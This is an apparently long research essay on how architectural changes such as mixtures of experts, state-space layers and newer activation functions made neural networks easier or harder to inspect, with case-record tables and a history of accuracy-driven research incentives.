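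In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) put a mixture-of-experts layer, with up to thousands of experts, between the two layers of a recurrent language model. Of their large models, the one that needed the least computation predicted news text slightly better than the best published model after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation. The router tended to favour the same few experts, so they added a training penalty for uneven use.

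In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus et al. (2021) built transformers with experts and simplified the routing to one expert per token. Their models trained up to seven times faster on the same hardware. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes an open model from the French company Mistral that has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Each token uses 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, slightly more than a quarter, because every token also goes through the attention layers.

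The motive was efficiency, but Shazeer and colleagues also reported that experts became "highly specialized based on syntax and semantics". If each expert had a subject, the router's choices would be an excellent way to inspect the model, because they would show, for example, that a medical expert had processed a medical question. Mistral's researchers looked for this in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers, using texts on subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They were surprised to find no obvious assignment of experts to topics, and the choice of expert followed syntax more than subject.

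### Whether a neuron or an expert stands for one concept

Dense networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several concepts. One neuron might respond to both legal citations and French verbs, and a person who sees it activate cannot tell which caused it. Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model processes only some of the tokens, so its neurons might each respond to fewer concepts.

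*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea on very small networks that compressed 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. The dense network stored more than one feature per number by letting features overlap. Mixtures with the same total number of parameters stayed closer to one feature per number, especially when they had many experts. But the overlap helped the dense network reconstruct the features more accurately than mixtures with few experts did.

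Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of computer code, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish tokens that illustrated the concept from tokens that did not, using between one and 64 neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, one should be enough. One neuron was often enough in mixtures of experts, while classifiers for dense models usually needed more. The classifiers did better on OLMoE, a mixture that uses 1 billion parameters per token, than on a related dense model that uses 7 billion. They also did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth of its experts, than on Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

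The comparison favoured mixtures in two ways. The team tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They then counted the best expert in the best layer, which favoured models with thousands of experts because they have more chances to contain one suitable neuron.

Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mixture of Wide Experts* when they looked at a layer's output instead of the neurons inside an expert. They trained dense models, standard mixtures and a redesigned mixture on 10 billion tokens each, with nearly equal computation per token. A language model then described what each output number responded to, and the researchers scored how well that description fitted new passages compared with descriptions of other output numbers.

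| Design | Prediction error | Readability of output numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Redesigned mixture | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The example with eight experts suggests why a standard mixture scored worst. A reader who sees only the output of 2.38 cannot tell that one expert contributed a large positive number and another a small negative one. The experts' summed output can therefore be harder to read even when the neurons inside each expert are easier to read. The experts in this experiment were unusually small, with eight neurons each and 38 of 768 experts active, so the result may not hold for commercial models.

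In the redesigned mixture, each expert can change only one output number, so experts never overwrite each other within a layer. When the researchers took the values of seven of these numbers from the prompt "A right angle is 90" and added them while the model read "A rectangle has four", its next word changed from "sides" to "degrees". But the redesign kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement over the dense model. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a readable mixture that performs about as well as dense models. This is a weaker result than matching a standard mixture, since developers adopt mixtures to beat dense models.

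Researchers who have each expert's output can also separate a layer's summed output into each expert's contribution. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, did this for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Their list had about a million features per layer. They counted an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplied, on average, at least a fifth of the feature's activation. Between 85% and 93% of the features, depending on the layer, had one or two dominant experts.

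A language model's labels for the features in one layer revealed recognisable specialities in many experts. One dealt with Java and another with web-page code. Such narrow specialities help to explain why Mistral's comparison of broad subjects found so little specialisation. Still, each expert in that layer dominated more than 7,000 features on average, so a label such as "Java" leaves out a great deal.

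In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 in one group. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for a random selection. The router may send unrelated subjects to the same expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found signs of experts with mixed subjects in two Qwen models, though only from a small number of examples.

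An expert usually has several narrow skills. In some experts these skills share a clear theme, and a short label can be useful as long as readers don't take it for a complete description.

### What the router's choices reveal

Herbst and colleagues had a language model label every expert in 14 layers across three models. A second language model then used the labels to distinguish passages that strongly activated an expert from passages that strongly activated other experts. It usually scored above 0.8 out of 1.

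They also wrote sentences to test the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert labelled as completing set phrases should become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. The predicted expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. Experts were inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, but this is weak evidence because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts per token, so an expert picked at random would be inactive 87.5% of the time.

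Much of the routing does not depend on the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, recorded the router's weights in three models on exam questions from nine fields. In each layer they examined in detail, the same two to five experts were prominent across fields and together received up to 70.5% of the weight. Words such as "the" and "which" regularly activated these experts. Suppressing them in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%.

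The researchers did not suppress other experts for comparison, so part of the damage may come from disrupting the layer. They also recorded the weights mostly at the last token of the question. Multiple-choice questions often end the same way regardless of subject, which would make routing look more uniform than it is.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a more basic reason for caution. A router calculates its scores directly from the activations, so tokens with similar activations are sent to similar experts. The routing is therefore a much less detailed record of the activations. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition maths problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts. One model's solutions to different problems shared at least as large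 a percentage, so routing reflected which model wrote a solution at least as much as which problem it solved.

Routing on the prompt poorly predicted routing during the response. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts, but once the model began to answer the question, its routing diverged from the routing on the passage. A safety monitor that checked only routing on the prompt could miss this difference.

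Explanations of routing are improving, but they still miss a lot. A language model using Lasy and colleagues' descriptions predicted when an expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 when it used descriptions based on the tokens each expert receives most. On OLMoE, their method scored 0.60.

### An estimate that fails when experts switch

Mixtures have also made gradients less reliable for finding which parts of a model mattered for an answer. Researchers can test a part by changing it and running the model again, but a large model has too many parts to test them all. They often use gradients to estimate which changes would have large effects, which works when the output changes smoothly.

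In a mixture of experts, the layer's output can jump. If expert 8's score in the example rose from 0.6 to just over 1.0, expert 8 would replace expert 6. If the first number in expert 8's output were 5, the first number in the layer's output would jump from 2.38 to 4.27 when the experts switched. A gradient calculated before the switch would not reflect this jump.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They replaced experts in up to three layers and compared the estimated change in the model's preference between two answers with the actual change. They then repeated the test while forcing later layers to keep their original experts.

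| Model | Average error, experts free to switch | Average error, experts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0553 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

Switching experts therefore caused nearly all of the error. A correction removed between 22% and 63% of the error, depending on the model and the set of questions. The correction currently takes more computation than making the change and running the model, which defeats the purpose of an estimate. Researchers can still test changes directly as well as before, so they have lost only a quicker way to estimate the effects.

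### Replacing the attention map with a running state

A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it has to keep their keys and values in memory. State-space models and linear attention instead keep a running state of fixed size, which they update at every token. Generating the next token therefore takes the same computation and memory after 100 tokens as after 100,000. Mamba, released in December 2023, is the best-known model of this kind.

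If the state is a single number h, the update at token t is

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ·xₜ

yₜ = cₜ·hₜ

where x is the input, y is the output, a sets how much of the old state remains, b how much of the input enters, and c how much of the state the layer reads out. Let a be 0.5 and let b and c be 1. Inputs of 4, 2 and 6 then produce states of 4, 4 and 8. The state after two tokens would also have been 4 if the inputs had been 8 and 0, so the state alone doesn't show which earlier token mattered.

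But anyone who has a, b and c can work backwards. The final output is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 8, and the numbers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 do the job of attention weights. In general, the weight that position i gives to an earlier position j is

cᵢ · (aᵢ · aᵢ₋₁ · … · aⱼ₊₁) · bⱼ

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) uses this idea to recover an implied attention map from Mamba, in which a, b and c vary with the input. Tools made for attention maps can then run on the result.

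The recovered maps are harder to use than a transformer's attention maps. Their weights need not add up to 1, as the example shows, and Mamba produces about a thousand times as many maps as a transformer. They also have the same limits as explanations. To make Mamba's outputs easier to explain, *LaTIM* (2025) breaks the model's calculation down into contributions from one token to another, which lets researchers adapt more of the methods they use on transformer attention.

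Methods that don't depend on attention have carried over better. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three of them on Mamba and similar models. The first steers a model by adding a pattern of activations that separates, for example, factual answers from invented ones. The second reads a provisional prediction of the next token from a middle layer. The third looks for the correct answer inside a model trained to give a wrong one. Most of these methods worked, and changing a model's running state, which a transformer doesn't have, could also steer it.

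*Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba with a transformer of similar size and found that most of their features were alike. But no one has done comparable work on large models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, it is still unclear how recurrent states store information, whether concepts overlap in them, and how to trace causes from one update to the next.

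Many current models are hybrids that use both kinds of layer, and *LaTIM* notes that these often outperform models with only one. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, 36 of the 48 layers use linear attention and the other 12 use ordinary attention. Researchers can still compute attention maps for those 12 layers, but information about a name at the start of a document can also reach the end through the running states of the other 36. A low weight on the name in every remaining map therefore does not prove that the model ignored it.

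### Hyper-connections, a change too recent to code

Developers have also begun to alter the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes through the whole model and to which each layer adds its output. Many research methods read or edit this list. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes how hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, replace the list with several parallel streams and learned rules for mixing them, and how a 2025 version restricts the mixing to keep training stable. The motive is stability and better benchmark scores, which would put the change in the broad class. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not directly transfer. The difficulty may be small. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites evidence that the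 streams mix very little and that readable features gather in one of them, and it reads predictions from each stream separately. However, its own fine-tuned models showed little sign of a dominant stream, and which stream mattered depended on the prompt. The design is too new and too little used for a case record.

### Coding the two changes

The code for mixtures of experts is "gained", although the gain is modest. People can record the router's choices, label experts and switch them off, which they can't do with a dense layer. But gradient estimates have become less reliable, so someone who relied mainly on them could defend "weakened". The evidence on readability is mixed.

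Whether anyone noticed at the time that mixtures of experts might be easier to interpret depends on the starting date. Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that experts specialised, but did not present this as a way to inspect the model. Herbst and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues among those that suggested mixtures might be easier to interpret. That paper appeared five years after the first design but less than two years after *Switch Transformers*. *Switch Transformers* is the better starting point because the change in question is the replacement of feed-forward layers in transformers.

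| Case record | Dense feed-forward layers to mixtures of experts |
|---|---|
| Motive | Saving computation (strict class) |
| Handle before | Neurons that worked on every token |
| Effect | Gained |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by others in 2022 |
| Recovered | Not applicable |

For state-space and linear-attention layers, "weakened" fits better than "lost", because people can still calculate implied attention maps, and hybrid models keep some ordinary ones. "Moved elsewhere" would understate the loss, because there are a thousand times as many maps to read.

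| Case record | Attention to state-space and linear-attention layers |
|---|---|
| Motive | Saving time and memory on long texts (strict class) |
| Handle before | An attention map from every layer |
| Effect | Weakened |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by others, three months after Mamba |
| Recovered | Partly, through implied attention maps |

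## Experiments that measure how inspectable an architecture is

Most of the codes so far depend on a judgement about what people could read before and after a change. Some researchers have measured readability directly by giving several designs the same test, usually on single units such as a learned filter in a vision model or a neuron in a language model.

### Vision models from AlexNet to ConvNeXt

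Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many concepts had a matching unit. They collected pictures in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the parts of the pictures that activated it most strongly (the top 0.5%) and compared these with the labelled areas:

overlap = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

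Suppose a unit's marked areas and the lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, with 200 pixels in both. The overlap is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. Anything above 0.04 counted as a match, so 77 shared pixels would have been enough. This threshold is low, but among the units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

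In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had units matching the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking suggests that once vision researchers had switched to learned features, pursuing accuracy made those features easier to interpret. But the networks differ in many ways, including the width of this layer, which has 2,048 units in ResNet and 256 in AlexNet. Tripling the layer's width made AlexNet match many more concepts, although its accuracy fell slightly. Width cannot explain the whole ranking, because VGG matched more concepts than GoogLeNet with half as many units.

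The team also ran experiments that changed one thing at a time, which show causes more clearly. Batch normalization rescales the activations in each layer to speed up training. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit. The theory predicts this for an efficiency change, although ResNet also uses batch normalization and still came first. Batch normalization has no case record here because it adds to a network rather than replacing one design with another. Anyone who included it in the strict class would probably code it "weakened".

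Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, much as the lender in the earlier example replaced income and debt with mixtures of the two. A later layer can undo the mixing, so the network can still give the same answers, but the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ in how readable their units are. The result also counts against the idea that training picks arbitrarily among equally accurate versions of a model, because the original units should then have been no more readable than the mixtures.

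In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, and 76,000 of them passed the quality checks.

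People were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. When the researchers made the task harder for two models by choosing new pictures with slightly less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply, which showed that people had learned what activated a unit most but not how it behaved in general.

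The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether newer models are more readable. Bau and colleagues counted concepts in one layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units from many layers. Suppose 100 of the 256 units in one layer each match a different concept, and 400 of the 2,048 units in another do. The second layer matches four times as many concepts, but a unit picked at random is only about half as likely to match one. A researcher would prefer the second layer for finding a unit that detects dogs, but the first for explaining every unit. The tests also differ on patterns that have no name, since a unit that responds to an unusual curve may be easy to predict from examples but match none of the 1,197 labels.

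*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) measures how readable a model's units are with a program that judges how similar pictures look, instead of with human participants. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with participants would have cost about $25,000. The program's scores agreed well with people's results, and the team used it on every unit of 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less readable units. The models differ in training data and size as well as architecture, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

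### From ReLU to smooth and gated activations

The last of the thirteen changes affects the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. Older networks mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-style models later used GELU, a smooth version, and many current models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums, g and u:

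ReLU: max(0, x)

GELU: approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x)

SwiGLU: g · sigmoid(g) · u

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If x is −1, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives about −0.16. If g is 2, SwiGLU gives about 5.3 when u is 3 and −5.3 when u is −3.

Developers adopted newer activation functions such as GELU and SwiGLU because they made models more accurate or training more stable, but the switch from ReLU could make neurons harder to interpret. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero on a token, it has no effect there and a reader can ignore it, whereas GELU and SwiGLU neurons almost never output exactly zero. A SwiGLU neuron can also be strongly positive for one reason and strongly negative for another, so it may need two explanations.

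However, all three functions act on each neuron separately. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that this makes the network more likely to align concepts with individual neurons. No such function acts on embeddings, so their numbers can be mixed freely without changing the model's output.

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested whether a different function could strengthen this effect. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's number by its share of the layer's total after taking exponentials:

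SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If four neurons have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the result is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a concept with its own neuron is almost unchanged. A concept spread over all four as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

"Softmax Linear Units" compared pairs of models trained in five sizes, one with the SoLU activation function and one without. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

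| Model size | Readable neurons, standard model | Readable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The models in each pair had the same size, data and training settings, so the new design very probably caused the gain in the smaller models. At 64 layers, the difference was about five of the 60 neurons tested in each model, which could easily be chance.

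SoLU on its own made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The team fixed this by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size. With it, the model performed about as well as the standard one, and training was less than 1% slower. But LayerNorm also enlarges the weak, spread-out patterns that SoLU shrinks. The team suspects that the model uses these patterns to carry concepts that have no neuron of their own. Someone who read only the neurons before LayerNorm could miss those concepts and believe they understood the whole layer.

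The researchers later lost confidence in their measure because it covers only strong activations. A neuron may respond to one thing when it is very active and to several others when it is less active. Zimmermann and colleagues' harder task showed that tests of vision models have the same weakness.

### Whether single neurons were readable all along

Many researchers gave up on single neurons after 2022 and turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and the two are counted separately because a SwiGLU neuron can take either sign. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about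 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions of a single job, so the increase does not measure the effect of architecture.

Cammarata's vision experiment is closer to a controlled comparison. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the original GoogLeNet, were easy to read. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to read. Network Dissection had also ranked GoogLeNet's last layer as less readable than those of VGG and ResNet. Changes made for performance therefore seem to have improved readability, at least in the last layers of vision models.

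A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the Goodfire post little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

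People who look hard enough can find something in common between almost any two pictures. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A good test of a neuron's description is therefore whether it predicts something new.

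*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description as broad as "American places" would probably be good enough for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, the other model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was switched off, putting these simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix.

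Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If this is typical, people lose little by ignoring weak activations, and ReLU's exact zeros matter less than they seem to. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models and found that many needed a larger share of their neurons to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one token could therefore be about twenty times longer in the largest model, even if each neuron is just as readable.

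Researchers elsewhere have also found neurons more useful than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons break a model's activity into as few pieces as sparse autoencoders do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

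*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether this kind of readability is useful. Neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. The audit is better evidence of understanding than a high readability score, because the auditor learned something about the model that people could check.

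None of these studies compares ReLU with GELU or SwiGLU in otherwise identical language models. The code is "unchanged" because people can still read and switch off single neurons, and current SwiGLU models seem more readable than researchers expected. This code is tentative, and someone who gives more weight to the loss of exact zeros, or to the need to explain both positive and negative activations, could choose "weakened".

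| Case record | ReLU to smooth and gated activations |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy and stable training (broad class) |
| Handle before | Single neurons, at exactly zero when inactive |
| Effect | Unchanged |
| Noticed at the time | Not applicable |
| Recovered | Not applicable |

### What it costs to make a transformer sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured the drawbacks of a much more readable design. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

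One experiment compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values while keeping its error below a fixed limit. The remaining parts formed a circuit, and the researchers measured its size by counting its connections. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that was equally good at predicting code.

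The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Dense models may use a similar method, but their circuits contain many more connections.

These sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense ones. Better training methods and software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect scattered connections ever to be as efficient as dense ones. Developers are therefore unlikely to use this design for their best models.

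For a model of a given size, removing more connections made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. However, the team has not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The figure of 100 to 1,000 also applies to only one method. SoLU barely reduced performance, though it improved inspectability much less.

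Using sparse models to explain dense ones may take less compute than other uses. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal from double to single quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They call these results preliminary.

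*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in dense models.

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, spending about a day on each. One determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

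That prediction is strong evidence of useful understanding, but Gao and colleagues had picked these three circuits because they looked simple. Even for the bracket task, the parts they studied had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out of their explanation had another 1,217. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and acknowledge that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

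## Who noticed, and what they did about it

If developers rarely count ease of inspection among their goals, they should seldom have mentioned how the thirteen changes affected it.

### What researchers get credit for

In 2022, Birhane and colleagues coded the values stated in highly cited machine learning papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on their approach. Three of its authors read 100 abstracts, picked out sentences that said why something was desirable or undesirable, and identified ten common values. The list includes performance, novelty, efficiency and simplicity, but not interpretability. The nearest category covers understanding a phenomenon and grounding work in theory. A sample of 100 abstracts from many fields can't show how rare concern for interpretability is.

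Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the field's priorities to how it measures progress. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. Until the mid-1980s DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed competitions in which teams would test their programs on new data. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one. It won easily the next year against more competitors. Researchers in language and vision soon adopted such tests, now called benchmarks.

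Accuracy benchmarks don't measure whether a model has parts that engineers can inspect or correct. Two speech recognisers that get the same share of words right will score the same, even if only one has a pronunciation dictionary that engineers can edit.

For about 25 years, other habits kept researchers from judging programs by accuracy alone. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for papers that also evaluated programs on theoretical and psychological grounds. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored programs that learned from little data. Tables that listed only accuracy later replaced most of these plots.

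Koch and Peterson also searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to AI. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the others stagnated. The others included decision trees and Bayesian networks, which were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s and which Koch and Peterson call explainable. They conclude that the field gave up explainability, among other things, in exchange for accuracy. However, the search didn't measure why researchers chose a method, and some of the papers about neural networks may be attempts to interpret them.

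In a 2015 essay that Nautilus reprinted, the linguist Christopher Manning begins with a colleague's joke that language processing was a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened". He complains of an "over-focus on numbers, on beating the state of the art" at recent conferences, and asks for more work on the structure of language. Although he disliked this focus on benchmarks, he was not persuaded by Michael Jordan's objection to black-box learning, and he doesn't discuss whether engineers would still be able to find out why a program made a mistake.

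In a 2017 award speech at a leading conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because, they said, nobody understood how the networks learned or reached decisions. Yann LeCun replied that avoiding methods that work better because nobody yet understands them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. They were arguing about neural networks in general, not about any particular way to inspect them.

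DARPA responded by funding research on models and explanations that people could understand, through its Explainable AI programme, announced in 2016. The programme also produced the trade-off chart that Rudin criticised. DARPA had earlier taught the field to compete on accuracy, and by the time it paid to make the results easier to explain, learned features already dominated computer vision.

### Four kinds of noticing

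The cases fall into four groups. In some, the designers conceded a loss, as Breiman did when he gave random forests an F for interpretability. In others, they claimed a gain, as Vaswani and colleagues did for self-attention. In a third group, someone else pointed out the loss, as Hugging Face's developers did when they documented that fused kernels could not return attention maps. In the fourth, nobody clearly mentioned the loss, as when Stockfish's printed scores disappeared.

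| Who mentioned the effect within two years | Changes |
|---|---|
| Designers, as a loss | Random forests; end-to-end driving |
| Designers, as a gain | Self-attention |
| Other people | Embeddings; direct robot control; fused kernels; mixtures of experts; state-space layers |
| Nobody, as far as the records show | Learned image features; neural translation; end-to-end speech recognition; neural chess evaluation |

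The switch from ReLU is left out because it is coded "unchanged", so there was no effect to notice. Designers mentioned the effect in three of the other twelve cases. That fits the prediction, but silence in the other nine doesn't prove indifference, since a designer may have thought the loss too obvious or too small to mention.

A claimed gain in explainability may not be real. Koch and Peterson write that transformers' denser parameters made them harder to explain, the opposite of what the designers had hoped.

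The record contains only adopted changes, so it has no cases where someone noticed the lost inspection method and stopped the change. To see whether noticing can make a difference, we have to look at designs that people held back.

### Google's debuggable search formula

In 2008 Google ranked web pages with a formula that its engineers had tuned by hand. The formula combined about 200 measurements, such as how many other pages link to a page. *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes a second-hand account from inside the company. According to that account, Google's best learned model had become as good as the formula, and sometimes better, on the company's own measures of quality, but Google kept the formula.

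The US government's antitrust case against Google later revealed how engineers used it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of a call in which Nayak, a senior search engineer, typed in a search and opened an internal debugging window. The window displayed a table of the ten results, with each one's total score and its score on every main signal. Nayak could also compare any two results signal by signal.

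This works because the parts combine simply. According to the notes, each main signal is a weighted sum of logarithms of raw signals:

score = w₁ · log x₁ + w₂ · log x₂ + …

Suppose a signal adds the base-10 logarithms of a page's links and clicks, with a weight of 2 for links and 1 for clicks. Page A has 1,000 links and 10 clicks, so it scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Page B has 10 links and 1,000 clicks, so it scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Page A ranks higher because links contribute 6 points to its score and only 2 to page B's. If page A turns out to be junk, the engineer knows that its links raised its score too much.

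Google had a problem with content farms, companies that paid students 50 cents an article to fill huge websites with text meant to attract searches. The number of links to a page was one of Google's signs of quality, and in about 2008 the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim started a team to find better ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records Kim's explanation that Google builds most signals by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim said that Microsoft's complex learned systems, by contrast, were hard to repair, and that deep learning had made the problem worse.

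Google's engineers do only part of the tuning by hand. For most signals, a program fits a curve to data on pages, clicks and the judgements of human raters. Google limited the kind of learning that left engineers without named parts to adjust. One important signal, Navboost, isn't learned. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* reports that Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it as a big table of how many clicks each page received for each search. An engineer can look up an entry, much as translation engineers once did in a phrase table.

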